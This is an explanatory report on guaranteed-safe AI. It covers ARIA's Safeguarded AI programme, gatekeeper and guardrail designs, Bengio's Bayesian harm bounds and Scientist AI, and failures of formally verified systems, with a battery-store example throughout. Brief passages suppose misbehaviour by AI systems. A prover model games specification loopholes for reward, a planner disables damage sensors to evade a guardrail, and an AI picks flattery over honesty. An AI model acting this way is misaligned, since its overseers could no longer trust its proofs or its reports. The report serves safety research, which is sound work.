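The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research, has put £59 million into building the tools that guaranteed-safe AI would need. The programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 framework, wrote its first plan. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, later took over as director and rewrote the plan.

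### The gatekeeper workflow

The first plan centred on a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that models the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes how people would build one. For the battery store, the steps would be:

1. **Build the world model and specification.** AI models draft the heating equations and the temperature limit with help from battery experts. Teams of people then audit the equations, because every later step treats them as the truth about what can happen.
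2. **Set up the proof search.** Other AI models learn to prove bounds on the probability of breaking the limit. A proof checker, itself formally verified, checks their certificates.
3. **Train a controller.** A training loop turns a powerful AI model into a neural network that plans the charging and is easy to verify. If the verifier finds a case that breaks the limit, such as a hot afternoon when the cells reach 63 °C, that case can go back into the training.
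4. **Deploy.** Stakeholders make a go/no-go decision, and the controller starts work with a more cautious backup behind it.

Dalrymple gives an example of a specification more elaborate than a temperature limit, which bounds the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for harm it didn't cause, but the AI can also meet the specification while failing to prevent harm. If the store's fans fail in a heatwave and doing nothing would lead to a fire, a controller that could have prevented the fire but didn't would still comply.

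A wrong limit also affects the controller, because training uses the specification. A controller trained with a 60 °C limit will tend to produce plans that allow temperatures up to 60 °C. If an engineer then lowers the limit to 50 °C, the gate will reject many of those plans until someone retrains the controller.

### When a deployed system turns out to be wrong

Dalrymple's plan deals more fully with errors in the world model than with errors in the specification. It keeps the monitor and backup from the 2024 framework, and the monitor would prioritize checking the claims that the safety proof relies on, such as a maximum heating rate for the cells.

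To handle specification errors, the plan includes an interface for "developing new safety specifications in light of shortfalls", version control, and ways for stakeholders to discuss acceptable risk. These would let people amend the limit from outside, as in the 2024 framework. But the plan doesn't establish who declares a shortfall, how quickly anyone must respond, or whether a deployed system loses its approval in the meantime. The go/no-go decisions apply to new deployments, so a store already in service could keep charging to 60 °C while people argued about the limit.

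### The pivot of 2025 and the thesis of 2026

In November 2025 ARIA abandoned the machine-learning part of the programme. It had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for this work, according to its list of funded projects, *Safeguarded AI*. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that recent AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He said many of the capabilities the money was meant to produce would probably arrive anyway, and that he had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the award.

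Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, reports that the £18 million went into tools for writing, storing and checking formal models. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Its programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, explains that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available.

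Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow, which the original strategy depended on heavily, had become less likely. Dalrymple had modelled AI development as a game in which countries and companies choose whether to use superhuman AI only with quantitative safety guarantees. In this model, cooperation could be rational for all of them if the safe path took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. Rapid progress probably makes cooperation harder, since players give up more by waiting when unconstrained AI is already very useful. Ammann's thesis instead emphasises making society more resilient.

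This changes who could correct a mistake. Dalrymple had imagined the tools as the basis of a global system for checking that AI complies with internationally agreed norms, and fixing a mistaken norm might have required international agreement. With a voluntary toolkit, the battery store's owner can lower the limit in an afternoon, but can also raise it or not use a gate at all.

The cybersecurity work does have a timetable for finding mistakes. ARIA is funding eight projects, worth £22 million, that use AI to prove properties of software and hardware. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), warns that a specification may be incomplete and that its assumptions may fail in deployment. Teams therefore work in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a system, one week for an independent red team to attack it, and one week to review the results and choose the next target.

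For the battery store, this would mean paying people every two months to try to damage a cell without exceeding 60 °C. They might well discover the problem with aged cells. But a project team has only a week to review the red team's report and pick its next target, so it may be tempted to choose a more ambitious one instead of repairing the old specification.

### Tools for revising a specification

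Ammann wants models, specifications and proofs to have version control, much as software does. Engineers could make a copy, called a branch, of the store's specification and lower the limit there to see which proofs fail. Once they were satisfied, they would merge the branch into the live version.

Merging ordinary text files can hide a conflict. Suppose one engineer lowers the limit to 50 °C while another, working in a different file, adds a charging plan that peaks at 58 °C. The two edits don't overlap, so a text-based tool will accept both. Ammann's proposed system would merge the formal objects and identify the constraint that the combination violates. Someone would still have to decide whether to drop the plan or the new limit.

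The system could also refuse to store a change unless it came with a proof. Such an update gate might lock in the old limit, depending on what the proof has to show. If every stored certificate must satisfy the current limit, a single certificate for a 58 °C plan would block the change to 50 °C. The engineers would have to remove every plan above 50 °C first. A better rule would label each certificate with the version of the specification it was proved against. The new limit could then take effect immediately, and the old certificates would remain true but no longer authorise anything. Ammann's thesis leaves the choice of rule open.

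Other tools would help people find out what to change. Elicitation tools would help people express knowledge that is tacit or spread among several of them. A technician may know that old cells run hot without realising that the model ignores age. Auditing tools would look for hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples, and iteration tools would help teams update their models and guarantees as they learn.

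Most of this is still a goal, although the programme can build on existing technology:

| Tool | What already exists | What the programme wants |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | Small trusted checkers, such as Lean's kernel | Fast parallel checking for many AI agents |
| Version control | Branching and merging for text and data | Branching and merging for models, specifications and proofs |
| Writes conditional on proofs | Databases and proof checkers, mostly as separate systems | A database in which storing a theorem includes checking its proof |
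| Elicitation and auditing | Early tools that compare formal statements with written requirements | Tools that uncover unstated needs and hidden assumptions |
| Run-time monitoring | Monitors derived from verified models, as in robotics | Monitoring for a much wider range of models |

ARIA has funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, which are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new modelling languages. The software will take longer. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the funding call, *ARIA*, allows 27 months for the database and 30 for the user interface, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue.

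### What it costs to lower the limit

Suppose the store has 1,000 charging plans, each with a certificate, when the engineers lower the limit from 60 °C to 50 °C. The general results about how heat moves through a cell all still hold, because they don't depend on the limit. The effect on the certificates for individual plans depends on how the engineers recorded them.

If a certificate records only that m(p) ≤ 60, it can't show that the plan meets the new limit, even if the plan peaks at 35 °C. If it records the tightest bound that the prover found, m(p) ≤ B(p), it remains sufficient whenever B(p) ≤ 50. The store's plans might divide like this:

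| Bound in the certificate | Peak predicted by the model | Number of plans | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C or less | 50 °C or less | 600 | One comparison each |
| Between 50 °C and 60 °C | 50 °C or less | 150 | A tighter proof |
| Between 50 °C and 60 °C | Above 50 °C | 250 | A different plan, since no valid proof exists |

The engineers may not know which of the last 400 plans they can save until they try. At 10 minutes per attempt, trying them all would take about 67 hours on one machine, or 80 minutes on 50 machines.

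A certificate for the controller is different because it has to cover every situation the controller might meet. One kind that both theses mention uses a *barrier function*, h(x), which gives a number for each state x of the store. In a simple version, the certificate proves three things:

- h(x) ≤ 0 in every permitted starting state
- h(x) > 0 in every state that breaks the limit
- the controller never takes the store from a state with h(x) ≤ 0 to one with h(x) > 0.

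The store therefore never reaches a state that breaks the limit. Lowering the limit doesn't affect the proof about the controller's steps, since neither the controller nor the model has changed. But h(x) must now also be positive for every temperature between 50 °C and 60 °C. Suppose T is the temperature of the hottest cell. If h(x) = T − 48, h(x) is already positive across that range, so the certificate still holds. If h(x) = T − 57, a store at 55 °C has h(x) = −2, and the certificate fails. The engineers then need a new barrier function and possibly a new controller.

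The engineers also have to prove that the backup works when it takes over earlier. If cells warm by another 3 °C after the handover, the backup must now take over by 47 °C, instead of by 57 °C under the old limit.

Some cells may already be at 55 °C when the new 50 °C limit takes effect, so no controller can guarantee that they will always stay within it. The engineers would need a temporary specification, for example that these cells get no hotter and cool to 50 °C within half an hour. They should prove in advance that the backup can meet this specification.

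The gate should enforce the lower limit without waiting for the new proofs. The 600 plans with sufficient certificates can run, and when none of them is suitable, the backup can cool the store or keep it idle. If the gate kept the old limit until every proof was ready, the store could run dangerous plans after the danger was known.

*Raising* the limit from 50 °C to 60 °C needs no new proofs about the plans, because any plan that stays below 50 °C also stays below 60 °C. The effort of producing new proofs therefore discourages people from making a specification stricter but not from loosening it. A store that wants protection against careless loosening needs another check, such as a review by outside experts.

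Correcting the world model usually invalidates more. If the engineers add 8 °C to the predictions for aged cells, the old certificates describe a model that is no longer in use. One extra theorem could rescue some of them. If the new prediction m′(p) is never more than 8 °C above the old one, then

m′(p) ≤ m(p) + 8 ≤ B(p) + 8,

so a certificate with B(p) ≤ 42 still guarantees that the plan stays within 50 °C. The engineers would have to prove the rest again.

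Ammann wants checking to be incremental, so that adding a fact doesn't require rechecking the whole database. But an amendment replaces a fact, so the software must also track which proofs relied on the old one.

### Is proof still the bottleneck?

The labour needed for proofs used to be a strong reason not to change a verified system. According to ARIA's call for proposals, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI has greatly reduced the labour needed for some kinds of proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff took 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages.

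An Anthropic experiment is closer to what happens after an amendment, because it involved proving something again. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the company's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first proof had taken 11 days and some direction from a researcher. The second was one-seventh the length of the first and took 28.7 hours without such direction. The agents reused 47 proved lemmas from the first attempt, much as a battery engineer might reuse theorems about heat.

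But the agents also received the definitions and a list of 60 statements to prove. They didn't have to formulate the theorem, which is the step that corresponds to writing a specification. Axiom's project exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. This shows that formal checking is good at finding gaps in arguments, but a definition that describes the wrong object may not leave a gap to find.

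Proof is likely to remain difficult for some of the systems ARIA cares about. Ammann warns that it may be infeasible to find a conventional proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She suggests training another neural network to serve as the certificate, much as h(x) does. For some hardware, the difficulty starts with the specification. ARIA notes that the behaviour of a processor's instructions is typically specified only in prose, in ambiguous documents hundreds of pages long.

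For the battery store, proof would be a small part of the delay. If a regulator meets twice a year, an error found at a random time waits an average of three months, or about 2,190 hours, for a decision. Even on one machine, the 67 hours of proof attempts would add only about 3% to that wait. Ammann makes the general point in her thesis that as proof scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter published in SoTA Letters, she writes that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

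Better provers could make flaws in specifications a bigger problem. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on ARIA's tools, because a proof must cover every case and is therefore much harder to fake than a test result. But a model rewarded for accepted proofs can earn that reward by finding a loophole in the specification, such as the one that lets a sorting program return an empty list.

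### Whose specification?

Choosing a temperature limit also means choosing how much risk other people should bear. Ammann wants the people affected to have a say, and ARIA has funded six teams to work on this and related problems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the teams' projects, including Markus Brill's on combining people's safety preferences and Aviv Ovadya's on writing specifications through public deliberation.

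The method of combining preferences can change the result. Suppose five groups propose these limits for the store:

| Group | Preferred limit |
|---|---|
| Owner | 60 °C |
| Grid operator | 58 °C |
| Hospital that buys the power | 55 °C |
| Firefighters | 48 °C |
| Neighbours | 45 °C |

The average is 53.2 °C and the median is 55 °C. If the owner exaggerates and asks for 100 °C, the average rises to 61.2 °C, but the median doesn't change. The median is harder to manipulate, but 55 °C still isn't safe, since aged cells are dangerous above 50 °C. A vote can't settle a question about battery chemistry, so it would be better to ask the groups what probability of fire they would accept, and then ask experts which temperature limit achieves it.

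Ammann's thesis also proposes bargaining methods, which look for a compromise that all sides prefer to having no agreement. The result depends heavily on what happens if they don't agree. If the 60 °C limit stays until everyone agrees on a new one, the owner has little reason to compromise. If the store must run at 45 °C in the meantime, the owner has a strong reason to settle, but the neighbours may prefer to keep negotiating.

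People also need a way to challenge a specification after it is adopted. Ammann lists "contestability" among the things institutions will have to sustain, but leaves open how to do it. For the store, somebody would have to decide whether a firefighter can demand a review, who pays for the tests, and whether the limit drops during the review. Another of the six projects, Cullen O'Keefe's on law-following AI, may offer some answers. If a specification is tied to the law, people might be able to challenge it through existing courts and legislatures.

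Privacy could hinder such challenges. Ammann's thesis calls for certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information, and one of the six teams is working on privacy-preserving verification. This would let the store prove to a regulator that its plans meet the limit without revealing the plans to competitors. But if the store also kept its world model secret, outsiders could not notice that the model has no variable for the age of a cell.

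## Guardrails that learn their world model

An AI system that learned its world model from data might discover that aged cells run hot. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 guaranteed-safe framework, proposed a cautious AI in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024). It would consider many theories of the world at once and reject an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. He reasons that if the correct theory is among the plausible ones and predicts such harm, the AI will reject the action.

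A guardrail that learns its world model could correct many of the model's errors without an engineer's help. But it can't correct an error shared by every theory it considers, and better predictions don't correct a wrong definition of harm.

### Weighing theories by their predictions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, made the idea precise. A theory τ gives a probability for every possible set of observations, and for harm from each possible action. The system starts with a prior probability P(τ) for each theory. After observing data D, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the theory's posterior probability:

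P(τ | D) = P(τ) P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) P(D | τ′),

where the sum runs over every theory τ′ in the hypothesis class.

Suppose the battery store's system has two theories. Under the age-blind theory, which has a prior of 0.95, age makes no difference to temperature. Under the ageing theory, which has a prior of 0.05, cells heat more as they age, and the store's aged cells run 8 °C hotter than new ones. A reading is "hot" if an aged cell is at least 4 °C warmer than the age-blind theory predicts. Suppose also that a hot reading has a probability of 0.8 under the ageing theory and 0.1 under the age-blind theory. If readings are independent, each hot reading multiplies the odds on the ageing theory by 8. The odds start at 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, so after k hot readings they are 8ᵏ/19.

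Now consider a charging plan that would take aged cells to 57 °C if the ageing theory is right. The limit is 50 °C. Let the probability of breaking it be 90% under the ageing theory and 0.1% under the age-blind theory:

| Hot readings in a row | Probability of the ageing theory | Average risk over both theories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 29.6% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 69.4% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 86.8% |
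| 4 | 99.5% | 89.6% |

A guardrail with a 5% limit on average risk would allow the plan at first and block it after one hot reading. The store can collect these readings safely, because the ageing theory also predicts hotter cells on gentle plans that peak at 30 °C.

A majority of wrong theories can still outweigh the right one in an average. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the guardrail always acts on the most pessimistic estimate, it will never underestimate the risk. But among millions of theories, some very strange ones would predict high risk, so the guardrail has to decide which theories are plausible enough to count.

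### Two bounds on the risk of harm

One bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from a single fixed distribution. It also assumes that the theories are distinct, that they could be numbered in a list, and that the true theory τ* has a prior probability above zero. Under these assumptions, the posterior concentrates on τ* as data accumulate.

Let h(τ) be the probability of harm that theory τ predicts for a proposed action. The guardrail finds the theory τ̃ with the highest value of P(τ | D) h(τ), which is a theory both plausible and pessimistic. Once τ* has the highest posterior,

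P(τ* | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) h(τ*).

The left inequality holds because no theory is more probable than τ*, and the right one holds because τ̃ maximises the product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃), so the true risk is at most what the cautious theory predicts. The theorem does not specify how many observations are needed for this bound to hold.

Real charging data would break the independence assumption, since yesterday's charging affects today's temperatures and the planner changes its behaviour as it learns. The other bound allows for this. It relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δP(τ*). The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α < δP(τ*), then with probability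 at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, and

h(τ*) ≤ the highest h(τ) among the kept theories.

The ageing theory has a prior of 0.05, so if it is true, 90% confidence (δ = 0.1) requires α below 0.005. With α = 0.004, the guardrail keeps the ageing theory from the start and blocks the 57 °C plan before any hot reading. If age makes no difference, two readings that aren't hot would reduce the ageing theory's probability to 0.0026, and the guardrail would then drop the theory and allow the plan.

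### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are present or absent, and the agent can see them. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average reward are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

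The agent starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists. It plays for up to 25 turns, favouring arms it expects to give high rewards and updating its beliefs after each reward. The guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated risk of explosion exceeds a limit C, and the episode ends if it forbids all ten arms. Across 10,000 episodes, the researchers compared the two cautious guardrails with one that averages over the posterior and a "cheating" one that has access to the hidden list.

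Even the cheating guardrail allowed frequent explosions at C = 0.1, because a 10% risk on every turn adds up to about 93% over 25 turns. With a low enough limit, it almost eliminated explosions, and the averaging guardrail had none. The guardrail based on the second bound blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so it had few explosions but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were common. In between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, though at some settings it had more explosions and earned less reward than averaging did. Its extra caution brought no clear advantage over averaging in this game.

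Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees that the estimated risk is at least the true risk with a probability of 1 − 1,024α. Once α reaches about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. For larger values, the guardrail still overestimated risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. Its good overall record came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less.

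The true list was always among the 1,024, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the truth is missing.

### When no theory mentions age

Suppose the ageing theory has a prior of zero because nobody thought of age as a variable. After k hot readings, Bayes' rule gives

P(ageing | k hot readings) = (0 × 0.8ᵏ) / (0 × 0.8ᵏ + 1 × 0.1ᵏ) = 0.

The age-blind theory assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 100 hot readings in a row, but its posterior remains 100% because the guardrail has no alternative theory. The guardrail therefore still estimates the risk of the 57 °C plan at 0.1% and allows it. The second bound offers no protection because it would require a positive α smaller than zero, which is impossible.

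With a larger class of theories, the posterior usually moves towards whichever available theory best predicts the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews such results and notes that collecting more data generally doesn't fix a wrong model. Sometimes the posterior doesn't settle at all. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two equally biased coins, one favouring heads and the other tails. If those coins land heads 70% and 30% of the time, the system assigns the first a probability of 98.6% after seeing five more heads than tails. It assigns the second the same probability whenever tails later lead by five, and it will keep switching between the two forever.

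The best available theory can also be wrong about danger. Suppose the store's class of theories omits ageing but includes a theory, with a prior of 1%, that the thermometers on aged cells read 8 °C too high. Hot readings support this theory as strongly as they would have supported the ageing theory, and four in a row raise its probability to 97.6%. The system now predicts the readings very well but wrongly concludes that the cells are cool.

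Whether readings can repair an error therefore depends on which theories the system has:

| Error in the store's world model | Can readings repair it? |
|---|---|
| The ageing theory has too low a prior, but not zero | Yes, usually within a few readings |
| The theory adds 5 °C for age instead of 8 °C | Yes, if the class includes a range of values |
| All the thermometers are on new cells | No, until someone moves them |
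| No theory mentions age | No |
| Theories of ageing and of faulty thermometers predict the same readings | No, but a second type of sensor could |

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted online, argues that the harm bound is circular. To know that the class contains the true theory, people would have to show that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem they started with. This objection holds for open-ended uses, where nobody could list everything that matters. The check is easier for a battery store, since experts can list the main causes of heating. A class that lacks the true theory may also protect the store by luck. For example, a false theory that aged cells have poor cooling would block the same plans as the true one, though no theorem guarantees that the class will contain such a theory.

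Changing the rewards doesn't supply the missing theory either. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an AI that chooses between honesty and flattery. It finds that if the AI's beliefs rest on a wrong model, increasing the reward for honesty is not enough to ensure honest behaviour.

### Broader classes and the Scientist AI

Bengio's main remedy is to make the class of theories so broad that it leaves out very little. Theories would be computer programs of any length, and a theory that takes L bits to write would have a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. This favors simple theories while giving every theory in the class a nonzero prior.

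This works well for the store. If the ageing theory takes 20 more bits to describe than the age-blind one, it starts about a million times less probable. Each hot reading multiplies its odds by 8, or 2³, so it is ahead after seven hot readings and 99.9% probable after ten.

But with a prior this low, the second bound requires α to be below about one in ten million for 90% confidence. The guardrail must then take into account extremely improbable theories, including some that predict disaster from harmless plans. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the system.

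No computer can examine every program, so a neural network would have to estimate which theories are plausible. The network could overlook a plausible theory, which Bengio calls the "really serious danger" because sampling theories from the same network is unlikely to reveal the omission. He suggests adding a separate, more exploratory search and training the network on all the theories that people have written down. A published theory also has a short description, since a program can refer to the paper instead of restating it. The AI should then miss only theories that people have also missed. That would help with ordinary battery ageing, which chemists have studied, but not with an unknown fault in a new type of cell.

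*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) developed these ideas into a proposal called Scientist AI. One part of the system generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system has no goals of its own. It could help with research or act as a guardrail for other AIs, provided that it is at least as capable as the AI it guards. The short-term plan is to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model, and the long-term plan is to train a new one from scratch. Bengio launched an organisation, LawZero, to pursue the work in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. Researchers were still building the system in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

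*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a mathematical case for the design, without experiments. The training data distinguish facts, such as measurements, from claims that somebody made. If a manual gives 60 °C as the safe limit for every cell, the data record only that the manual gives this limit, so the trained system, called the Predictor, can treat the limit as uncertain.

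Training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about, which should leave it with no reason to resist or steer a correction. The paper's main theorem states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous systems at any one level of training error before training starts, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. The researchers argue that both are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated false assurances of safety and nothing in training pushes a system towards them. They acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either number in practice.

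The theorem concerns hidden goals, so it doesn't cover an honest mistake about aged cells. It measures danger by the posterior, not by the real world, and doesn't establish whether the data reveal the relevant hazards. The paper still requires the class to contain a correct model, and defends this on the grounds that natural language, mathematics and code can together express any known scientific theory. But the neural network may not find the ageing theory even if the language can express it.

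Keeping the Predictor disinterested also slows its learning. Observations made after deployment can enter the training data only at the next training run. If the store retrains every six months, a lasting correction could take that long. In the meantime, an operator could include the latest readings in each question, since the Predictor's answers depend on the context it receives.

### Disagreement and poor fit

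Another remedy is to act cautiously when theories make different predictions. This protects the store from the first day if the class includes the ageing theory. If the class contains only the age-blind theory and the faulty-thermometer theory, both predict that the 57 °C plan is safe, so the guardrail allows it.

A system could also make its beliefs respond less strongly to data, in case its model is wrong. Jewson describes methods that raise P(D | τ) to a power w below 1. With w = 0.5, three hot readings would raise the ageing theory from 5% to 54%, instead of 96%. The system would be slower to recognise a real danger, and a theory with a prior of zero would stay at zero. A sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with a slightly different model, would expose the error only if someone tried a model that included age.

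Bayes' rule only compares theories with one another, so a separate alarm could check whether any of them fits the data. It might sound when the data have a probability of one in a million or less under the whole class of theories. If the class contained only the age-blind theory, the alarm would sound after six hot readings, since each has a probability of 0.1 and 0.1⁶ is one in a million. The backup could take over while people looked for the cause. If they then added the ageing theory with a prior of 0.05, the six stored readings would immediately raise its probability to 99.99%.

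Of these remedies, only the alarm could reveal that the class is missing a theory, and people would still have to supply that theory. Broadening the class can also keep the alarm from sounding. If the class includes the theory about faulty thermometers with a prior of 1%, the probability of six hot readings rises to about 0.3%, which is too high to trigger the alarm. A good fit to the thermometer data is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the store also checks the thermometers.

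### When the definition of harm is wrong

Even a perfect temperature model can't correct a definition of harm that uses the 60 °C limit. The designers could instead define harm as "damage to a cell" and let the system learn what causes damage. A wrong safe temperature would then be an error in the world model rather than in the specification, and evidence from swollen or failed cells could correct it.

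The words would still need interpreting. Bengio wants the AI to consider every plausible interpretation of harm, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes blocking an action if it is too likely to be harmful under any of them. But "damage" could include the slight loss of capacity that comes with every charge, and then the store could never operate. People would have to rule that interpretation out. They would also have to notice if the definition left out injuries to firefighters, since temperature readings can't show that such injuries matter. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves designers to choose the harmful event and doesn't settle how they should choose it.

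Learning can even favour the wrong definition. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories of what the harm signal means: that harm has happened, or that the system has recorded harm. While the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so learning can't distinguish them. If the recording fails, the data will tend to favour the theory about records. A planner could exploit this by disabling the damage sensors and then charging hot. The guardrail has to prevent the first such attempt, which it can do if it still includes the theory about real harm and tampering is harmful under that theory.

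## Verified systems whose specifications were wrong

Engineers have decades of experience with systems that met their formal specifications exactly and failed because the specifications were wrong. Their records show how people discover such errors and who fixes them.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft was in working order, according to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). Its automatic systems had kept two of its three braking devices locked for nine seconds after the first wheels touched the ground, as they were designed to do.

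The two devices were the ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift, and the thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air, so the designers made them wait for evidence that the aircraft had landed. Let C_L and C_R mean that a load of at least 6,300 kg is compressing the left and right main shock absorbers, and let v_L and v_R be the speeds of the left and right wheels in knots. Once the pilots had selected the devices, the conditions were:

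- spoilers: (C_L and C_R) or (v_L > 72 and v_R > 72)
- reversers: C_L and C_R.

The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which also depended on the wheels turning fast enough.

These rules worked like an action gate, though without a proof. The designers wanted to know whether the aircraft was on the ground, and they used the formulas to define "on the ground".

The definition failed at Warsaw. Air traffic control had warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew flew the approach about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. A strong tailwind further increased their ground speed. They also banked to the right against a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and the left shock absorber did not compress until the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the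 runway. The wheel-speed condition didn't help, because the left wheels were touching lightly at most and the tyres were probably sliding on a film of water.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, argues that nobody can judge whether a computer's behaviour mattered in such an accident without numbers. A rough calculation is possible from the official figures. The aircraft touched down at 87.5 metres per second and later slowed at an average of 2.1 m/s². Slowing at that rate from the first touch would have taken

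87.5² / (2 × 2.1) ≈ 1,820 metres,

so the aircraft would have stopped about 200 metres before the end of the runway. This is optimistic, since an aircraft resting on one leg can't brake that well, but it suggests that the nine seconds mattered. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, since they could still have abandoned the landing, and added that the design had limited their ability to brake.

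An over-strict gate in the battery store wastes money, but this one was dangerous because it blocked braking. The pilot noticed almost at once that the wheel brakes weren't working and asked his colleague for help. Neither of them could override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. The flight recorder shows a radio altitude of zero from the moment the right wheels touched, but the landing logic's formulas didn't use that reading.

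Six months later, the commission recommended that Airbus analyse whether crews could use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency without meeting the conditions, and consider allowing more reverse thrust. It asked Lufthansa to add landing distances for faster approaches to its manual, and the Polish authorities to improve weather reports and list the embankment in their airport information. The repair to the landing logic was still only a proposal at that point, and an override would let a pilot deploy the spoilers and reversers in the air, which the formulas were there to prevent.

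### Sixteen bugs around the proofs

The A320's landing logic was not a proof gate, so it can't show how well machine-checked proofs work in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that did have such proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs:

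| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Interface with unverified code | 11 | Chapar assumed a reliable network but used one that can lose or duplicate messages |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

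The last row is impressive because the researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Users and developers of four *unverified* systems reported 12 such bugs in one year. Those systems were much larger and had many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have worked for what they covered.

Most of the interface bugs were world-model errors. Verdi, for example, erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. In another case, code generated from a verified program ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof didn't model memory use. Nine of the 11 interface bugs could make servers crash or hang.

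The gap in IronFleet's specification had done no harm, because the code handled duplicate requests correctly. To show that the specification didn't require this, the researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A bank using such a program might make the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and had not promised to guarantee this feature. They added a comment to the code but left the specification unchanged. No verifier could have settled this disagreement, because it was about what the specification was meant to guarantee.

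The tool bugs were more alarming. IronFleet's package contained incompatible libraries that crashed the prover. The build tool then reported that the program had passed, and it would have done the same for a program that asserted a falsehood.

Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs by reading code, comparing the systems, dropping messages, and interrupting disk writes. They then built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 automatically. One of its methods tests the specification by disabling random pieces of code and running the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require the missing piece. For three IronFleet functions, the tool needed averages of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to expose the gap. These tests can run automatically, but a person has to decide whether the missing feature matters.

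Some repairs were trivial. For example, the build tool only had to check for a crash before checking for success. Other repairs would have required new proofs about memory. Developers had fixed, or agreed to fix, six of the 16 bugs by the time the study appeared.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can violate its guarantee only if there is a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. If each had an independent 5% chance of a mistake, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time, and the mistakes would still have to match. Matching mistakes are more likely when an AI model writes the specification after reading the code.

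### Specifications that language models write

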